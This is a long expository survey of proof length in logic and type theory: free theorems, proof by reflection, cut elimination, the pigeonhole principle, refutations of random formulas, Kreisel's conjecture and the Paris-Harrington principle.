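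The argument works for code of any length. Even if r consists of a million lines that nobody understands, the proof of the theorem is the law, the code and a type check. When the programmer has written the types into the code, the type check follows the code's structure without running it. The theorem establishes that r's choice of which elements to keep, and in what order, depends only on the length of the list, but it doesn't determine what r does.

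That still makes testing much more powerful, because a single run on a list of positions shows what r does to all lists of that length. For example, if r turns the list of positions 1, 2, 3 into 3, 1, then it turns any list x, y, z into z, x. This follows from the theorem when a is the function that replaces each position with the element at that position.

Other types give other theorems, sometimes with an extra condition. A sorting function takes an ordering and a list, and the theorem for its type implies that if a function a preserves the order, applying a to every element and then sorting gives the same result as sorting first. An earlier paper by Wadler and Geoff Barrett had used nine general theorems about functions on lists and similar data to derive an algorithm. Wadler later found that five of the nine followed immediately from the types.

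All this depends on the programming language. Wadler's law is about the polymorphic lambda calculus, a small language in which every program finishes and no program can inspect the type it is working with. *Parametricity*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, contrasts this with ad hoc polymorphism, where a function may behave differently at different types. A function that reverses lists of letters but sorts lists of numbers would not satisfy the law.

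Other features of real languages also break or weaken the law. One is a built-in equality test that works on every type, which makes it possible to write a function that removes duplicates from any list. If a maps both 1 and 2 to 0, then removing duplicates from the list 1, 2 and applying a to each remaining element gives 0, 0, but applying a first and then removing duplicates gives a single 0. Wadler fixes this by recording in the type that the function uses equality. The theorem for the new type holds only for functions a that never map different elements to the same one.

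Unrestricted recursion is another such feature, because it allows computations that never end. In a language such as Haskell, which computes a value only when it is needed, r could ignore its input and return a list with one element whose computation never ends, while a could ignore its input and return 5. Applying r first and then a to each element gives a list containing 5, but applying a first gives a list whose only element never finishes computing. With unrestricted recursion, the theorem holds only when a is strict, meaning that its output is undefined whenever its input is. Wadler calls this "a significant restriction". Without general recursion, the pure calculus can still define every function that is provably total in second-order Peano arithmetic, a stronger version of PA, but it cannot express interpreters for most programming languages.

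Haskell also has an operation, seq, that forces the computer to evaluate a value immediately. In *The Impact of seq on Free Theorems-Based Program Transformations*, Johann and Voigtländer study how it affects these theorems. One of their examples concerns functions that filter a list with a test. By the original theorem, applying h to every element and then filtering by a test p gives the same result as filtering by "p holds after h" and then applying h. The two results can differ if the filter forces each element before testing it. Suppose the test accepts everything, h never returns a value, and the list contains only 0. If h is applied first, the filter tries to evaluate an undefined element and the whole computation fails. If the filter is applied first, it keeps the 0, and applying h then gives a list with one undefined element.

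Johann and Voigtländer show that the theorems can fail even if the functions one chooses, such as h, are strict and total (returning a defined value for every defined input). Programmers had believed for nearly a decade that these conditions were enough. For the filter theorem, the test p must also be defined, since seq can distinguish an undefined function from a function whose outputs are all undefined. Early versions of Haskell marked the use of seq in a function's type. Haskell 98 removed the mark because it burdened programmers, so one can no longer determine from a function's type whether the original theorem applies.

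### Proving a checker correct

Proof assistants are programs that help people write and check formal proofs. Their users can prove a checking program correct once and then run it on each object instead of writing a separate proof for each one. This is called proof by reflection.

Adam Chlipala's textbook chapter *Library Cpdt.Reflection* starts with even numbers in the proof assistant Coq. Two rules define evenness: 0 is even, and if n is even, so is n + 2. A direct proof that 256 is even applies the second rule 128 times. Each application also includes its value of n, which Coq represents in base one, as PA does. Written out in full, these numbers alone contain 254 + 252 + … + 2 = 16,256 successor symbols.

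The alternative is a short program that subtracts 2 repeatedly and returns "yes" if it reaches 0. Its type guarantees that a "yes" comes with a proof that the number is even, and Coq checks this once, when it accepts the program. The proof that 256 is even is then a call to the program on 256. This proof contains the number twice, which takes 512 successor symbols, plus a fixed wrapper. For 255 the program does not return "yes", so Coq rejects the proof.

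Coq still carries out the 128 steps when it checks the proof, but they do not appear in the text. In PA, the proof would have to include the trace of the program's run. The length of a Coq proof is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to check, because a short text can start a very long computation. Pudlák's definition of a proof format requires checking time to grow only polynomially with the length of the text, so it excludes such proofs unless they include the trace.

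Reflection can also turn a schema into an ordinary law. A Coq program cannot examine the structure of a statement, so Chlipala defines a data type that represents formulas as trees, which programs can take apart. Another program translates each tree back into the statement it represents. For formulas built from "true" with "and", "or" and "if … then", he proves by induction that every tree represents a true statement. The proof of any formula of this kind is then one application of the theorem to its tree. The theorem quantifies over trees, which replaces the "for every formula" that propositional logic lacks.

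His next example is a law with a side condition. Let + be any operation for which the placement of brackets makes no difference. To prove two long sums equal, a program removes the brackets from each and lists the terms in order. The law, proved once, is that two sums are equal if their lists are identical. The proof of ((a + b) + c) + d = (a + (b + c)) + d contains the two sides as trees and a one-step proof that their lists are identical. The terms can be anything, including expressions the program cannot analyse, because it only copies them.

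For harder problems, the checker may be too complicated to prove correct. *Lightweight proof by reflection using a posteriori simulation of effectful computation* points out that people then tend to write simple, slow procedures to keep the correctness proof manageable. A variant called certifying reflection avoids this by having an unverified program search for a certificate and a small verified program check it. To prove that a large number is not prime, for example, the first program can look for a factor by any method, including guesswork, and the second needs only one division. If a bug makes the search return a wrong factor, the check fails and there is no proof. The search time does not count towards the length of the proof, but the certificate does, so the method yields short proofs only when short certificates exist.

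## What does a proof cost when no general law can be used?

Without a general law, a proof may have to check cases one at a time and can become longer than anyone could write down. Sometimes a suitable law exists but can't be stated or used in the proof system. In other cases nobody knows a law that covers the statement, so it is unknown whether a short proof exists.

### Proofs without lemmas

A lemma is a statement that a proof establishes once and can then use many times. The cut rule allows this by letting one conclude B from a proof of A and a proof of B that assumes A. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen showed that any proof in first-order logic can be converted into a cut-free proof, which does not use this rule. Every formula in a cut-free proof is a part of the theorem, possibly with particular expressions in place of its variables. A cut-free proof therefore cannot use a general law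 unless the theorem already contains it.

The direct proof that 256 is even, in the previous section, applied the rule "if x is even, so is x + 2" 128 times. Lemmas make the proof much shorter. Applying the rule twice proves a first lemma, that x + 4 is even whenever x is. Applying that lemma twice proves a second for x + 8, and continuing this way, the seventh lemma shows that x + 256 is even whenever x is. Applying the seventh lemma to 0 completes the proof, for a total of 15 applications. For 2^1000, the proof takes 1,999 applications with lemmas and 2^999 without them. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) proves that for a family of this kind, proofs without lemmas (cut-free proofs) are longer than 2^n, while proofs with lemmas grow linearly in n. It also describes an algorithm that recovers the lemmas from the cut-free proofs.

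Nested lemmas can shorten a proof by far more than this. In 1979, Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov published the first examples in which removing the lemmas lengthens a proof by more than any stack of exponentials of fixed height, as Buss (2010) notes in *Gentzen and finitism*. The function 2^(2^(2^n)) is a stack of height three, while in their examples the height grows with n.

Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, used formulas about a single relation, which we can read as "x + 2^y = z". There are two premises:

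- for every x, the number x + 2^0 exists;
- if x + 2^y = z and z + 2^y = w, then x + 2^(y+1) = w.

The k-th formula states that, given these premises, there are numbers a₀ = 2^0, a₁ = 2^a₀, a₂ = 2^a₁ and so on up to a_k. These are 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536 and then numbers too large to write in this way.

To prove that they exist, let A₀(y) mean that x + 2^y exists for every x. It follows from the premises that 0 has this property and that y + 1 has it whenever y does, since adding 2^y twice adds 2^(y+1). Now let A₁(y) mean that adding 2^y to any number with property A₀ gives another number with property A₀. For the same reason, 0 has this property and y + 1 has it whenever y does. We can continue this way up to A_k, and each level takes a fixed number of lines.

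A_k(0) implies that adding 2^0 preserves the property A_(k−1). Since 0 has that property, so does a₀ = 1. This means adding 2^1 preserves A_(k−2), so a₁ = 2 has that property, and so on. After k of these steps, a_(k−1) has property A₀, which means a_k exists. The number of lines in the whole proof is proportional to k.

For k = 6, Orevkov gives a proof of at most 253 lines and shows that a resolution proof needs at least 10^19,200. Resolution is a method that computers use to search for proofs. It can derive simple general statements such as "x + 2^y exists for every x" for a particular y, but each use of the second premise raises y by only one. Reaching y = a₅ = 2^65,536 this way takes about 10^19,728 steps.

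The properties A₀, A₁, A₂ … make the lemmas increasingly complicated, and this complexity is what makes the shorter proofs possible. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, constructs proofs whose formulas have depth at most d, but whose cut-free versions have a size given by a stack of exponentials whose height is d minus a constant. Proofs with lemmas can still be far shorter when the length of their lines is counted. *Epsilon Calculus Provides Shorter Cut-Free Proofs* (2024) uses a sequence of theorems that have polynomial size, as do their proofs with lemmas, while no stack of exponentials of fixed height bounds the size of the cut-free proofs.

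A lemma can also make a proof longer if the proof uses it only once. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared proofs by OpenAI's models with those in mathlib, the main library of the proof assistant Lean. In OpenAI's collection, 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, versus 13% in mathlib.

### Laws that first-order logic cannot state

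In 1987, the philosopher George Boolos published a small inference that is valid in first-order logic but has no first-order proof that anyone could write down. Three of its premises define a function f on the positive whole numbers:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

So f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. The value f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos. The other two premises are that 1 has some property D, and that x + 1 has D whenever x does. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

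We could go from 1 to f(5, 5) one number at a time. According to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), every cut-free first-order proof needs on the order of f(5, 5) steps.

First-order lemmas would shorten the proof, but it would still be far too long to write out. Removing the lemmas from a proof with n symbols gives a cut-free proof whose size is at most a stack of roughly n exponentials. Since f(5, 5) is a tower of f(4, f(5, 4) − 1) twos, a first-order proof with lemmas would still need roughly f(4, f(5, 4) − 1) symbols.

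Second-order logic can also quantify over properties, and there the proof is short. Call a number reachable if it has every property that 1 has and that always passes from x to x + 1. Any such property holds for all reachable numbers, so we can use induction on them. We show that f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are:

- For n = 1, the value f(1, 1) = 2 is reachable, and each later value is the previous one plus 2.
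- Suppose the claim holds for n. Then f(n + 1, 1) = 2 is reachable. If f(n + 1, x) is reachable, so is f(n + 1, x + 1), because it equals f(n, f(n + 1, x)).

Therefore f(5, 5) is reachable, and it has D because D is one of the properties in the definition. The premises do not include induction, and first-order logic cannot define "reachable" because the definition refers to every property. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) reports that Benzmüller and Brown had two proof assistants check Boolos's short proof at essentially his level of detail.

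Gödel had stated the speed-up theorem, a general result about such reductions in proof length, in 1936. It compares a system of arithmetic with the system of the next higher order, which can also quantify over sets of the first system's objects. For every computable function h, some theorems have a proof of k lines in the higher system, for some k, but no proof of h(k) lines or fewer in the lower one.

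Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a simple argument for a similar result about adding an axiom. Let A be a sentence that PA cannot prove. With A as an axiom, "A or B" has a proof of a few lines for every sentence B. PA also proves some of these sentences without the axiom. Suppose we could compute an upper bound on the length of each one's shortest proof in PA. We could then decide whether PA proves "A or B" by checking every proof up to that length. But PA proves "A or B" exactly when PA with the axiom "not A" proves B, and no algorithm can decide what a consistent extension of PA proves, so no such bound can be computed.

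### The pigeonhole principle

Propositional logic has no quantifiers, so it cannot express a law about every number. The pigeonhole principle is the standard test of how much this lengthens proofs. It states that n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes without sharing. For each n, we can write the principle in propositional logic with a variable p_ij for "pigeon i sits in hole j". We use clauses, which are lists of variables and negated variables joined by "or". Some clauses state that each pigeon sits in at least one hole, and others that no two pigeons share a hole. We prove the principle for a given n by refuting these clauses, which means deriving a contradiction from them.

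In propositional resolution, every line is a clause, and the only rule infers "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x". A refutation ends with the empty clause, which is false. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes.

The obvious argument is to count the pigeons and the holes, but clauses are a very inefficient way to express counts. For example, stating that at least 50 of 100 variables are true takes about 10^29 clauses, one for each set of 51 variables, to require that at least one of them is true.

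Frege systems are the textbook systems of propositional logic, in which a line can be any formula. Formulas of moderate size can compute the binary digits of the number of true variables in a list. In 1987, Buss used such counting formulas to give Frege proofs of the pigeonhole principle whose size is polynomial in n. One such proof arranges the variables in a table, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the principle were false, each of the n + 1 rows would add up to at least 1, making the total at least n + 1, while each of the n columns would add up to at most 1, making the total at most n. The proof must also show that adding by rows gives the same total as adding by columns, which follows from simple laws of addition like the one behind N + 1 = 1 + N.

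### One uniform proof, many propositional proofs

Another proof of the pigeonhole principle, due to Stephen Cook, uses induction. Suppose n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes and no two share a hole. Remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, move it to the hole the last pigeon left. Now n pigeons sit in n − 1 holes, and still no two share a hole. After n − 1 rounds, two pigeons sit in one hole, which contradicts the assumption that no two share.

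In arithmetic, we prove one round for an arbitrary n. In propositional logic, we have to write out every round. The new arrangement is given by

q_ij = p_ij or (p_in and p_(n+1)j)

Each new formula contains three from the previous round, so after n − 1 rounds the formulas contain 3^(n−1) variables if we write them out in full. Extended Frege systems avoid this growth by allowing abbreviations. Each q_ij then takes a few symbols to define, and all the rounds together need about n³/3 definitions.

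Cook made this into a general method. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) describes his translation of proofs in PV₁, a weak theory of arithmetic for reasoning about efficient computations, into extended Frege proofs. An unknown number becomes a list of propositional variables for its binary digits. A function becomes a circuit, with an abbreviation for the output of each gate. A proof by induction becomes a chain of implications from one case to the next. The translation gives a separate proof for each number of digits, and the size of these proofs grows only polynomially with that number.

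The proof system must be strong enough for the translated steps. PA proves by a short induction that (ab)c = a(bc) for all numbers. PV₁ proves this too, so extended Frege systems have short proofs of the law for numbers with n digits. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) shows that resolution has no such short proofs, and neither do Frege systems whose formulas can alternate between "and" and "or" only a fixed number of times. The result for these Frege systems relies on Johan Håstad's lower bound for the principle that a grid with an odd number of points has no perfect matching (a division of all its points into neighbouring pairs).

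### Random formulas

For some statements that are rich in information, nobody knows a law that gives short proofs. A random 3-CNF formula consists of m clauses, each containing three variables chosen at random from a set of n, with each variable negated with probability 1/2. With 1,000 variables there are about 1.3 billion possible clauses, so a list of 10,000 clauses contains about 300,000 bits.

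Such a formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable, meaning that every assignment of true and false to the variables violates some clause. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with a probability of 7/8. The expected number of assignments that satisfy all the clauses is therefore

2^n × (7/8)^m

which is below 1 once m is greater than about 5.2n. For 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, it is below 10^−278. With the random proof steps of Bienvenu and colleagues, we could simply assume that the formula is unsatisfiable and accept this tiny probability of error. An ordinary proof has to show that this particular formula is not one of the exceptions, so it has to use the clauses.

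Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution almost always needs exponentially many lines to refute a random formula when m is a fixed multiple of n above the threshold. A later argument uses the fact that, in a random formula, every small set of clauses is satisfiable and every medium-sized set has many variables that occur in only one of its clauses. For each line of a refutation, consider the smallest set of the formula's clauses that implies it. This set has one clause for an original clause, and it is large for the contradiction at the end, since small sets are satisfiable. Each resolution step derives a line from two earlier ones, and the new line's set is at most as large as their two sets combined, so some line in between has a medium-sized set.

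That line must contain every variable that occurs in only one clause of the set. If it left one out, we could set that variable to satisfy its clause without affecting anything else, so the clause would be unnecessary. The line therefore contains a number of variables proportional to n. Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson showed how to convert any short resolution refutation into one without such wide lines, so no short refutation exists.

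In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that count the satisfying assignments of 3-CNF formulas in subexponential time, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no such algorithm exists. Such an algorithm gives a different kind of short proof, in which the algorithm's correctness is the general law and the trace of its run is the side condition. A theory that proves the law therefore has a subexponential proof for every unsatisfiable 3-CNF formula, although resolution still needs exponentially many lines for the random ones. These proofs are shorter only for enormous formulas. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than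 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

### A law about eigenvalues

A law by Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek gives short refutations when the number of clauses grows sufficiently faster than n. Suppose some assignment satisfies every clause. We write +1 for each literal (a variable or its negation) that the assignment makes true and −1 for each that it makes false. The three pairwise products of a clause's literals then add up to 3 if the literals are all equal and −1 otherwise.

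We can work out the total over all the clauses from a table M with a row and a column for each variable. For each clause that contains variables i and j, we add 1 to the entry M_ij if the clause negates both or neither, and subtract 1 if it negates only one. If a_i is the value of variable i, the total is

½ × (the sum of M_ij a_i a_j over all i and j) ≥ ½ λn

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of M, a number that one can compute from the table. This inequality holds for all 2^n assignments at once. In a random formula with many clauses, the positive and negative contributions to M mostly cancel out, and λn is small compared with m.

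The total is therefore not far below zero, so at least about a quarter of the clauses have three equal literals. These literals must be true because the assignment satisfies every clause. Each variable occurs about as often with a negation as without one, so only about half of all literals are true, or 1.5 per clause on average. The quarter with three true literals already accounts for half of the true literals, which leaves about one for each remaining clause. Every clause needs at least one, so nearly all the remaining clauses have exactly one. Nearly every clause therefore has an odd number of true literals.

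The next step is to find a small set of clauses in which every variable occurs an even number of times but the total number of negations is odd. When we multiply all the literals in the set, the variables cancel and the negations leave −1. A clause with one or three true literals contributes +1 to this product, so at least one clause must have exactly two true literals. If the formula contains enough of these sets without overlap, it has more such clauses than the eigenvalue allows and is therefore unsatisfiable.

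Feige, Kim and Ofek showed that sufficiently dense random formulas almost always contain enough of these sets. To refute such a formula, one lists the sets, counts the negations and checks a bound on the eigenvalue. In *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011), Müller and Tzameret used weak theories of arithmetic to turn this argument into short propositional refutations. The refutation still depends on the particular clauses, but only through a side condition that is much easier to check than all 2^n assignments.

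### The information needed to find a proof

Conditional complexity, K(proof | statement), leaves out the time a blind search takes, so it does not separate the hard formulas from the easy ones. Krajíček's measure separates them by adding the logarithm of the running time.

A program needs at least S steps to print a proof with S symbols, so the information required is at least log S. For resolution refutations of random 3-CNF formulas with n variables and 10n clauses, the information required grows in proportion to n. It grows no faster because a fixed program can write out a refutation that goes through all 2^n assignments. For N + 1 = 1 + N, it grew only with the logarithm of the number of digits.

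Some short resolution proofs also require a lot of information. For a satisfiable formula φ, one can prove the statement "φ has no resolution refutation with at most s lines" by giving an assignment that satisfies φ. Every clause that resolution derives from φ is also true under that assignment, so resolution cannot derive the empty clause, which is always false. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) shows that resolution has no easier way to prove such statements. Up to constant factors, proving one requires as much information as finding the easiest satisfying assignment. If φ encodes a cryptographic puzzle, a proof that φ has no short refutation therefore reveals the solution.

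### What is proved about stronger systems

Logicians have good lower bounds on proof length for Frege systems whose formulas have a fixed limit on alternations between "and" and "or". Krajíček (2026), in *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems and the lower bound problem for AC⁰[p]-Frege systems*, recounts that the pigeonhole principle needs exponentially long proofs in these systems, but has short proofs if the formulas can also count. *Efficient adversaries* (2026) explains the lower bound. If we assign some of the pigeons to holes at random, the formulas in a short proof almost always become too simple to prove the pigeonhole principle for the remaining pigeons and holes.

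If the formulas can count only remainders after division by a fixed prime p, the problem is much harder, and for more than thirty years nobody had a lower bound for such systems. In 2026 there was progress on some special cases. Braun's *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026) studied a version of resolution whose clauses can also state whether a sum of variables is odd or even. It proved that this system needs exponentially long refutations of a pigeonhole principle in which each pigeon's hole is given in binary. Pang's *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials* (2026) then showed that sufficiently strong lower bounds for an algebraic proof system would imply lower bounds for the systems that count remainders.

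*Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (Conneryd, 2026) uses Pang's result to prove that some random formulas have no polynomial-size refutations in which every formula has depth at most two. OpenAI's models came up with most of the proof. The paper also shows that these random formulas are too easy for the same method to work at greater depths, where the problem remains open.

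For unrestricted Frege systems, nobody has proved that any family of true formulas needs proofs of more than polynomial size. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) calls this a major open problem and contrasts it with intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" as a law. For intuitionistic logic, Pavel Hrubeš proved exponential lower bounds even for extended Frege systems. In classical logic, de Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues (2026), in *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems*, prove a superpolynomial lower bound on the length of Frege refutations with a limit on the size of each line, but only if the refutation derives a line again each time that line is used.

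Proving a lower bound for every possible proof system would be harder still. As *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* explains, all true propositional formulas have short proofs in some system exactly when NP = coNP, that is, when every problem in NP also has short certificates for its "no" answers. Proving NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials, and nobody has derived a lower bound for Frege proofs from it.

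Random 3-CNF formulas with 10n clauses need exponentially long refutations in resolution, but they may have short ones in a Frege system. Nobody has found a general law that would provide these short refutations or proved that no such law exists.

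## If every instance has a short proof, is there a general law behind them?

A general law gives short proofs of its instances. The logician Georg Kreisel conjectured a form of the converse for PA: if, for some fixed number c, PA proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on in at most c steps, then PA also proves "for all x, A(x)". Harvey Friedman included the conjecture in a list of 102 problems in 1975. It is still open for the usual form of PA, although logicians have proved it for some versions of the theory and refuted it for others.

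Without the limit on steps, the conjecture would be false. Let A(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA". If PA is consistent, it proves A(n) for each n, by decoding n and checking what it encodes. But "for all x, A(x)" means that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The obvious proofs of the instances are traces, which get longer as n grows. If Kreisel's conjecture is true, no fixed number of steps is enough for every instance, even with cleverer proofs.

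### From finitely many patterns to a law

The positive results start from the fact that proofs with at most c steps have only finitely many possible skeletons. A proof's skeleton lists the axiom schemas and rules it uses, in order, but leaves out the formulas. There are finitely many skeletons because PA has finitely many schemas and rules.

A skeleton can determine a good deal about what a proof proves. Santos and Kahle (2021), in *k-Provability in PA*, give an example with two schemas of propositional logic, where the arrow means "if … then":

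A → (B → A)

(A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

Suppose a proof uses an instance of the first schema as the premise of the second. Then A → (B → C) must match the first schema, so C must be the same formula as A, and the result is (A → B) → (A → A). If the proof then uses another instance of the first schema as the premise of this new line, A → B must match the first schema, so B must have the form D → A, and the result is A → A. Every proof with this skeleton therefore proves a formula of the form "if A, then A", however long A is. Unification means filling in blanks to make two patterns match, without fixing more than necessary.

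The same idea works for numbers. PA has the axioms "if S(x) = S(y), then x = y" and "0 is not S(x)". To prove that 2 is not 1,000, suppose that it is. Applying the first axiom twice gives 1 = 999 and then 0 = 998. But 998 is S(997), which contradicts the second axiom. This proof uses only three of the 1,000 successor symbols in the numeral. If we replace 997 with a parameter b, the same steps prove that 2 is not S(S(S(b))), so 2 is different from every number above 2.

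Hrubeš (2008), in *Kreisel's Conjecture with minimality principle*, shows that one version of PA proves a general law whenever there is a fixed c such that every instance A(n) has a proof of at most c steps. He replaces the terms in a proof with new symbols and writes down, as equations, only what the axioms and rules require of them. Proofs of at most c steps yield only finitely many possible sets of equations. If infinitely many instances have such proofs, two different numbers n and m must share a set, so the equations cannot determine the number. Unification shows that they require at most that it consist of k successor symbols in front of some b, where k is no larger than n or m and b can be anything. PA can therefore prove that A holds for every number from k on. If every instance has a short proof, adding the finitely many proofs for numbers below k gives the general law.

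This argument proves more than the conjecture requires. In Hrubeš's version of PA, short proofs of infinitely many instances, or of a large enough finite number of them, imply that A holds from some point on.

### Why the choice of axioms matters

Hrubeš's version replaces induction with the minimality principle (if any number has a property, there is a smallest number that has it). It also has only finitely many axioms about equality, such as "if x = y, then S(x) = S(y)". The usual version has the induction schema and a schema for equality (if x = y, then t(x) = t(y), for any expression t). The two versions prove the same theorems, but not in the same number of steps.

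With the induction schema, a short proof can use the structure of a particular number. For any number n, consider the equation

x + n = S(S(…S(x)…))

with n successor symbols on the right. For x = 0, it says that 0 + n = n. Suppose it holds for some x. Then S(x) + n = S(x + n), which is S followed by the n successor symbols and x. The equation for S(x) has n successor symbols followed by S(x) on its right-hand side. These are the same expression, with n + 1 successor symbols in front of x, so nothing remains to prove. This takes the same number of steps for every n. (It uses the laws 0 + y = y and S(x) + y = S(x + y), which PA proves once.)

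Putting the numeral for n in place of x gives n + n = 2n. PA can therefore prove, in a bounded number of steps, that any given even number is even. Infinitely many instances of "x is even" have short proofs, but there is no point beyond which all numbers are even.

With the minimality principle, the same argument gets longer as n grows. Suppose x is the smallest number for which the equation fails. Then x is not 0, so x = S(z) for some z, and the equation holds for z. As before, the equation then holds for S(z), but to get a contradiction we have to replace S(z) with x inside n successor symbols. This takes one step with the schema for equality, but a step for each symbol with the finite axioms. Hrubeš proves that in his version, no fixed number of steps is enough for all these sums, or even for all the equations that put the same number of successor symbols in front of 0 and of 0 + 0.

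Short proofs about even numbers do not refute Kreisel's conjecture, because half of the instances are false, but short proofs about multiplication would. A theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 lets us translate "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction" into the statement that a certain polynomial equation containing n has a solution in the natural numbers. We could then prove an instance by writing down a solution and evaluating both sides. The number of additions and multiplications is the same for every n. If PA could carry out each of them in a bounded number of steps, it would prove every instance in a bounded number of steps, but it still could not prove the general statement.

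Whether the conjecture is true therefore depends on which operations can be used to build expressions. Parikh (1973), in *Some results on the length of proofs*, treated addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers. This version has no expression "x + y", only a formula stating that z is the sum of x and y, and every expression is a 0 or a variable with successor symbols in front. Parikh proved the conjecture for this version and found an algorithm that decides whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines. Miyatake (1980), in *On the Length of Proofs in Formal Systems*, proved an analogous result for systems with more function symbols. According to Hrubeš, their work establishes the conjecture for PA with the induction schema if addition is a function symbol and multiplication is still a relation.

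If addition and multiplication are both function symbols, as in the usual form of PA, the problem is open. Hrubeš showed in 2007 that the conjecture is false if subtraction is a function symbol too. Subtraction adds no theorems about addition and multiplication, but it adds expressions that one can put into the schemas. But with minimality and finitely many equality axioms, the conjecture remains true when one adds any finite number of function symbols and axioms. Matthias Baaz had proved a special case in 1988, according to MathWorld's *Kreisel Conjecture*. His version restricts the minimality principle to properties of the form "there is a y such that …", where one can check the rest by computation.

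Unification is much harder in the usual form of PA. The schema for universal instantiation substitutes an unknown term into an unknown formula, and no algorithm can solve all the resulting matching problems. Santos and Kahle note that it is undecidable whether a formula has a proof with a given skeleton. It is still unknown in general whether an algorithm can decide if a formula has a proof of at most k steps, whatever its skeleton, but they describe values of k for which one can.

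*On Notions of Provability* (Santos, 2023) shows that an algorithm can decide whether a formula has a k-step proof exactly if we can compute, from k and the formula, a limit on how many symbols such a proof needs. If we have the algorithm, we can use it to check that a k-step proof exists, then search until we find one and count its symbols. If we can compute the limit instead, we can decide whether there is a proof by checking every text up to that length.

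Santos still described Kreisel's conjecture as open in 2023, and no proof or refutation seems to have appeared since. There is no consensus that it is true. *Variants of Kreisel's Conjecture on a New Notion of Provability* (Santos and Kahle, 2021) cites earlier work that gives several reasons to believe the conjecture is false.

### Why the limit has to be on steps

A fixed limit on the number of symbols in a proof would make the conjecture pointless, because the numerals get longer as n grows and only finitely many instances could have proofs within the limit. A limit on size therefore has to grow with the statement, but with such a limit the conjecture is false.

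Santos and Kahle prove that the conjecture fails when the limit is a computable function h of the statement. Their counterexample is again "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction". PA proves this statement for each n, so a program can search for the first proof of each instance and report its size. If h is the function this program computes, every instance has a proof within the limit, but PA does not prove the general statement. They write that it is not known whether the conjecture also fails for primitive recursive limits, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start.

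The finite consistency statements ("PA has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer") settle this question for PA. Checking every text of up to n symbols takes time exponential in n, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) recounts that Pudlák found proofs of these statements in PA whose size is polynomial in n. A polynomial bound is primitive recursive, and the general statement is again the consistency of PA.

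The short proofs exist because PA can define truth for formulas up to a given length, although it cannot define truth for all formulas at once. A proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols. Using the definition of truth for these formulas, PA proves that the axioms among them are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. A contradiction is not true, so no such proof ends in one. The definition of truth becomes longer and more complicated as n grows, so we cannot turn n into a variable and get a single proof for all n.

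Andrzej Mostowski used similar reasoning in 1952 to show that PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms. No finite set of PA's axioms is enough for all these proofs. If one were, we could add a few more axioms to make it strong enough for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply, and the resulting finite set would prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls such reasoning non-compact and argues that logicians have overlooked it when analysing whether consistency is provable.

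Polynomial-size proofs of the instances can exist even when the general statement is that a theory stronger than PA is consistent. Freund and Pakhomov add slow consistency to PA, a weakened form of PA's consistency that PA cannot prove. They show that PA has polynomial-size proofs that no proof of at most n symbols in this stronger theory reaches a contradiction. Pudlák conjectured that PA has no such polynomial-size proofs about the theory formed by adding PA's ordinary consistency statement instead. Proving his conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP.

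### The Paris-Harrington principle

The second example of a general law that cannot be proved, although each of its instances can, is about colourings. Suppose we give each n-element subset of {0, 1, …, N − 1} one of k colours. We call a set of these numbers homogeneous if all its n-element subsets have the same colour, and large if its number of elements is at least its smallest member. For example, {3, 10, 50} is large, but {4, 10, 50} is not. The Paris-Harrington principle states that for all k, m and n there is an N such that every colouring has a large homogeneous set with at least m elements. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington proved in 1977 that the principle is true but that PA cannot prove it.

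For particular values of k, m and n, even a very weak theory can prove that N exists by naming a suitable N and checking every colouring. But the necessary N grows so fast that these proofs are far too long to write down. PA has much shorter proofs. For each fixed n and k, a natural proof covers every m, using induction for formulas with up to n − 1 alternating quantifiers ("there is", "for all", "there is" and so on).

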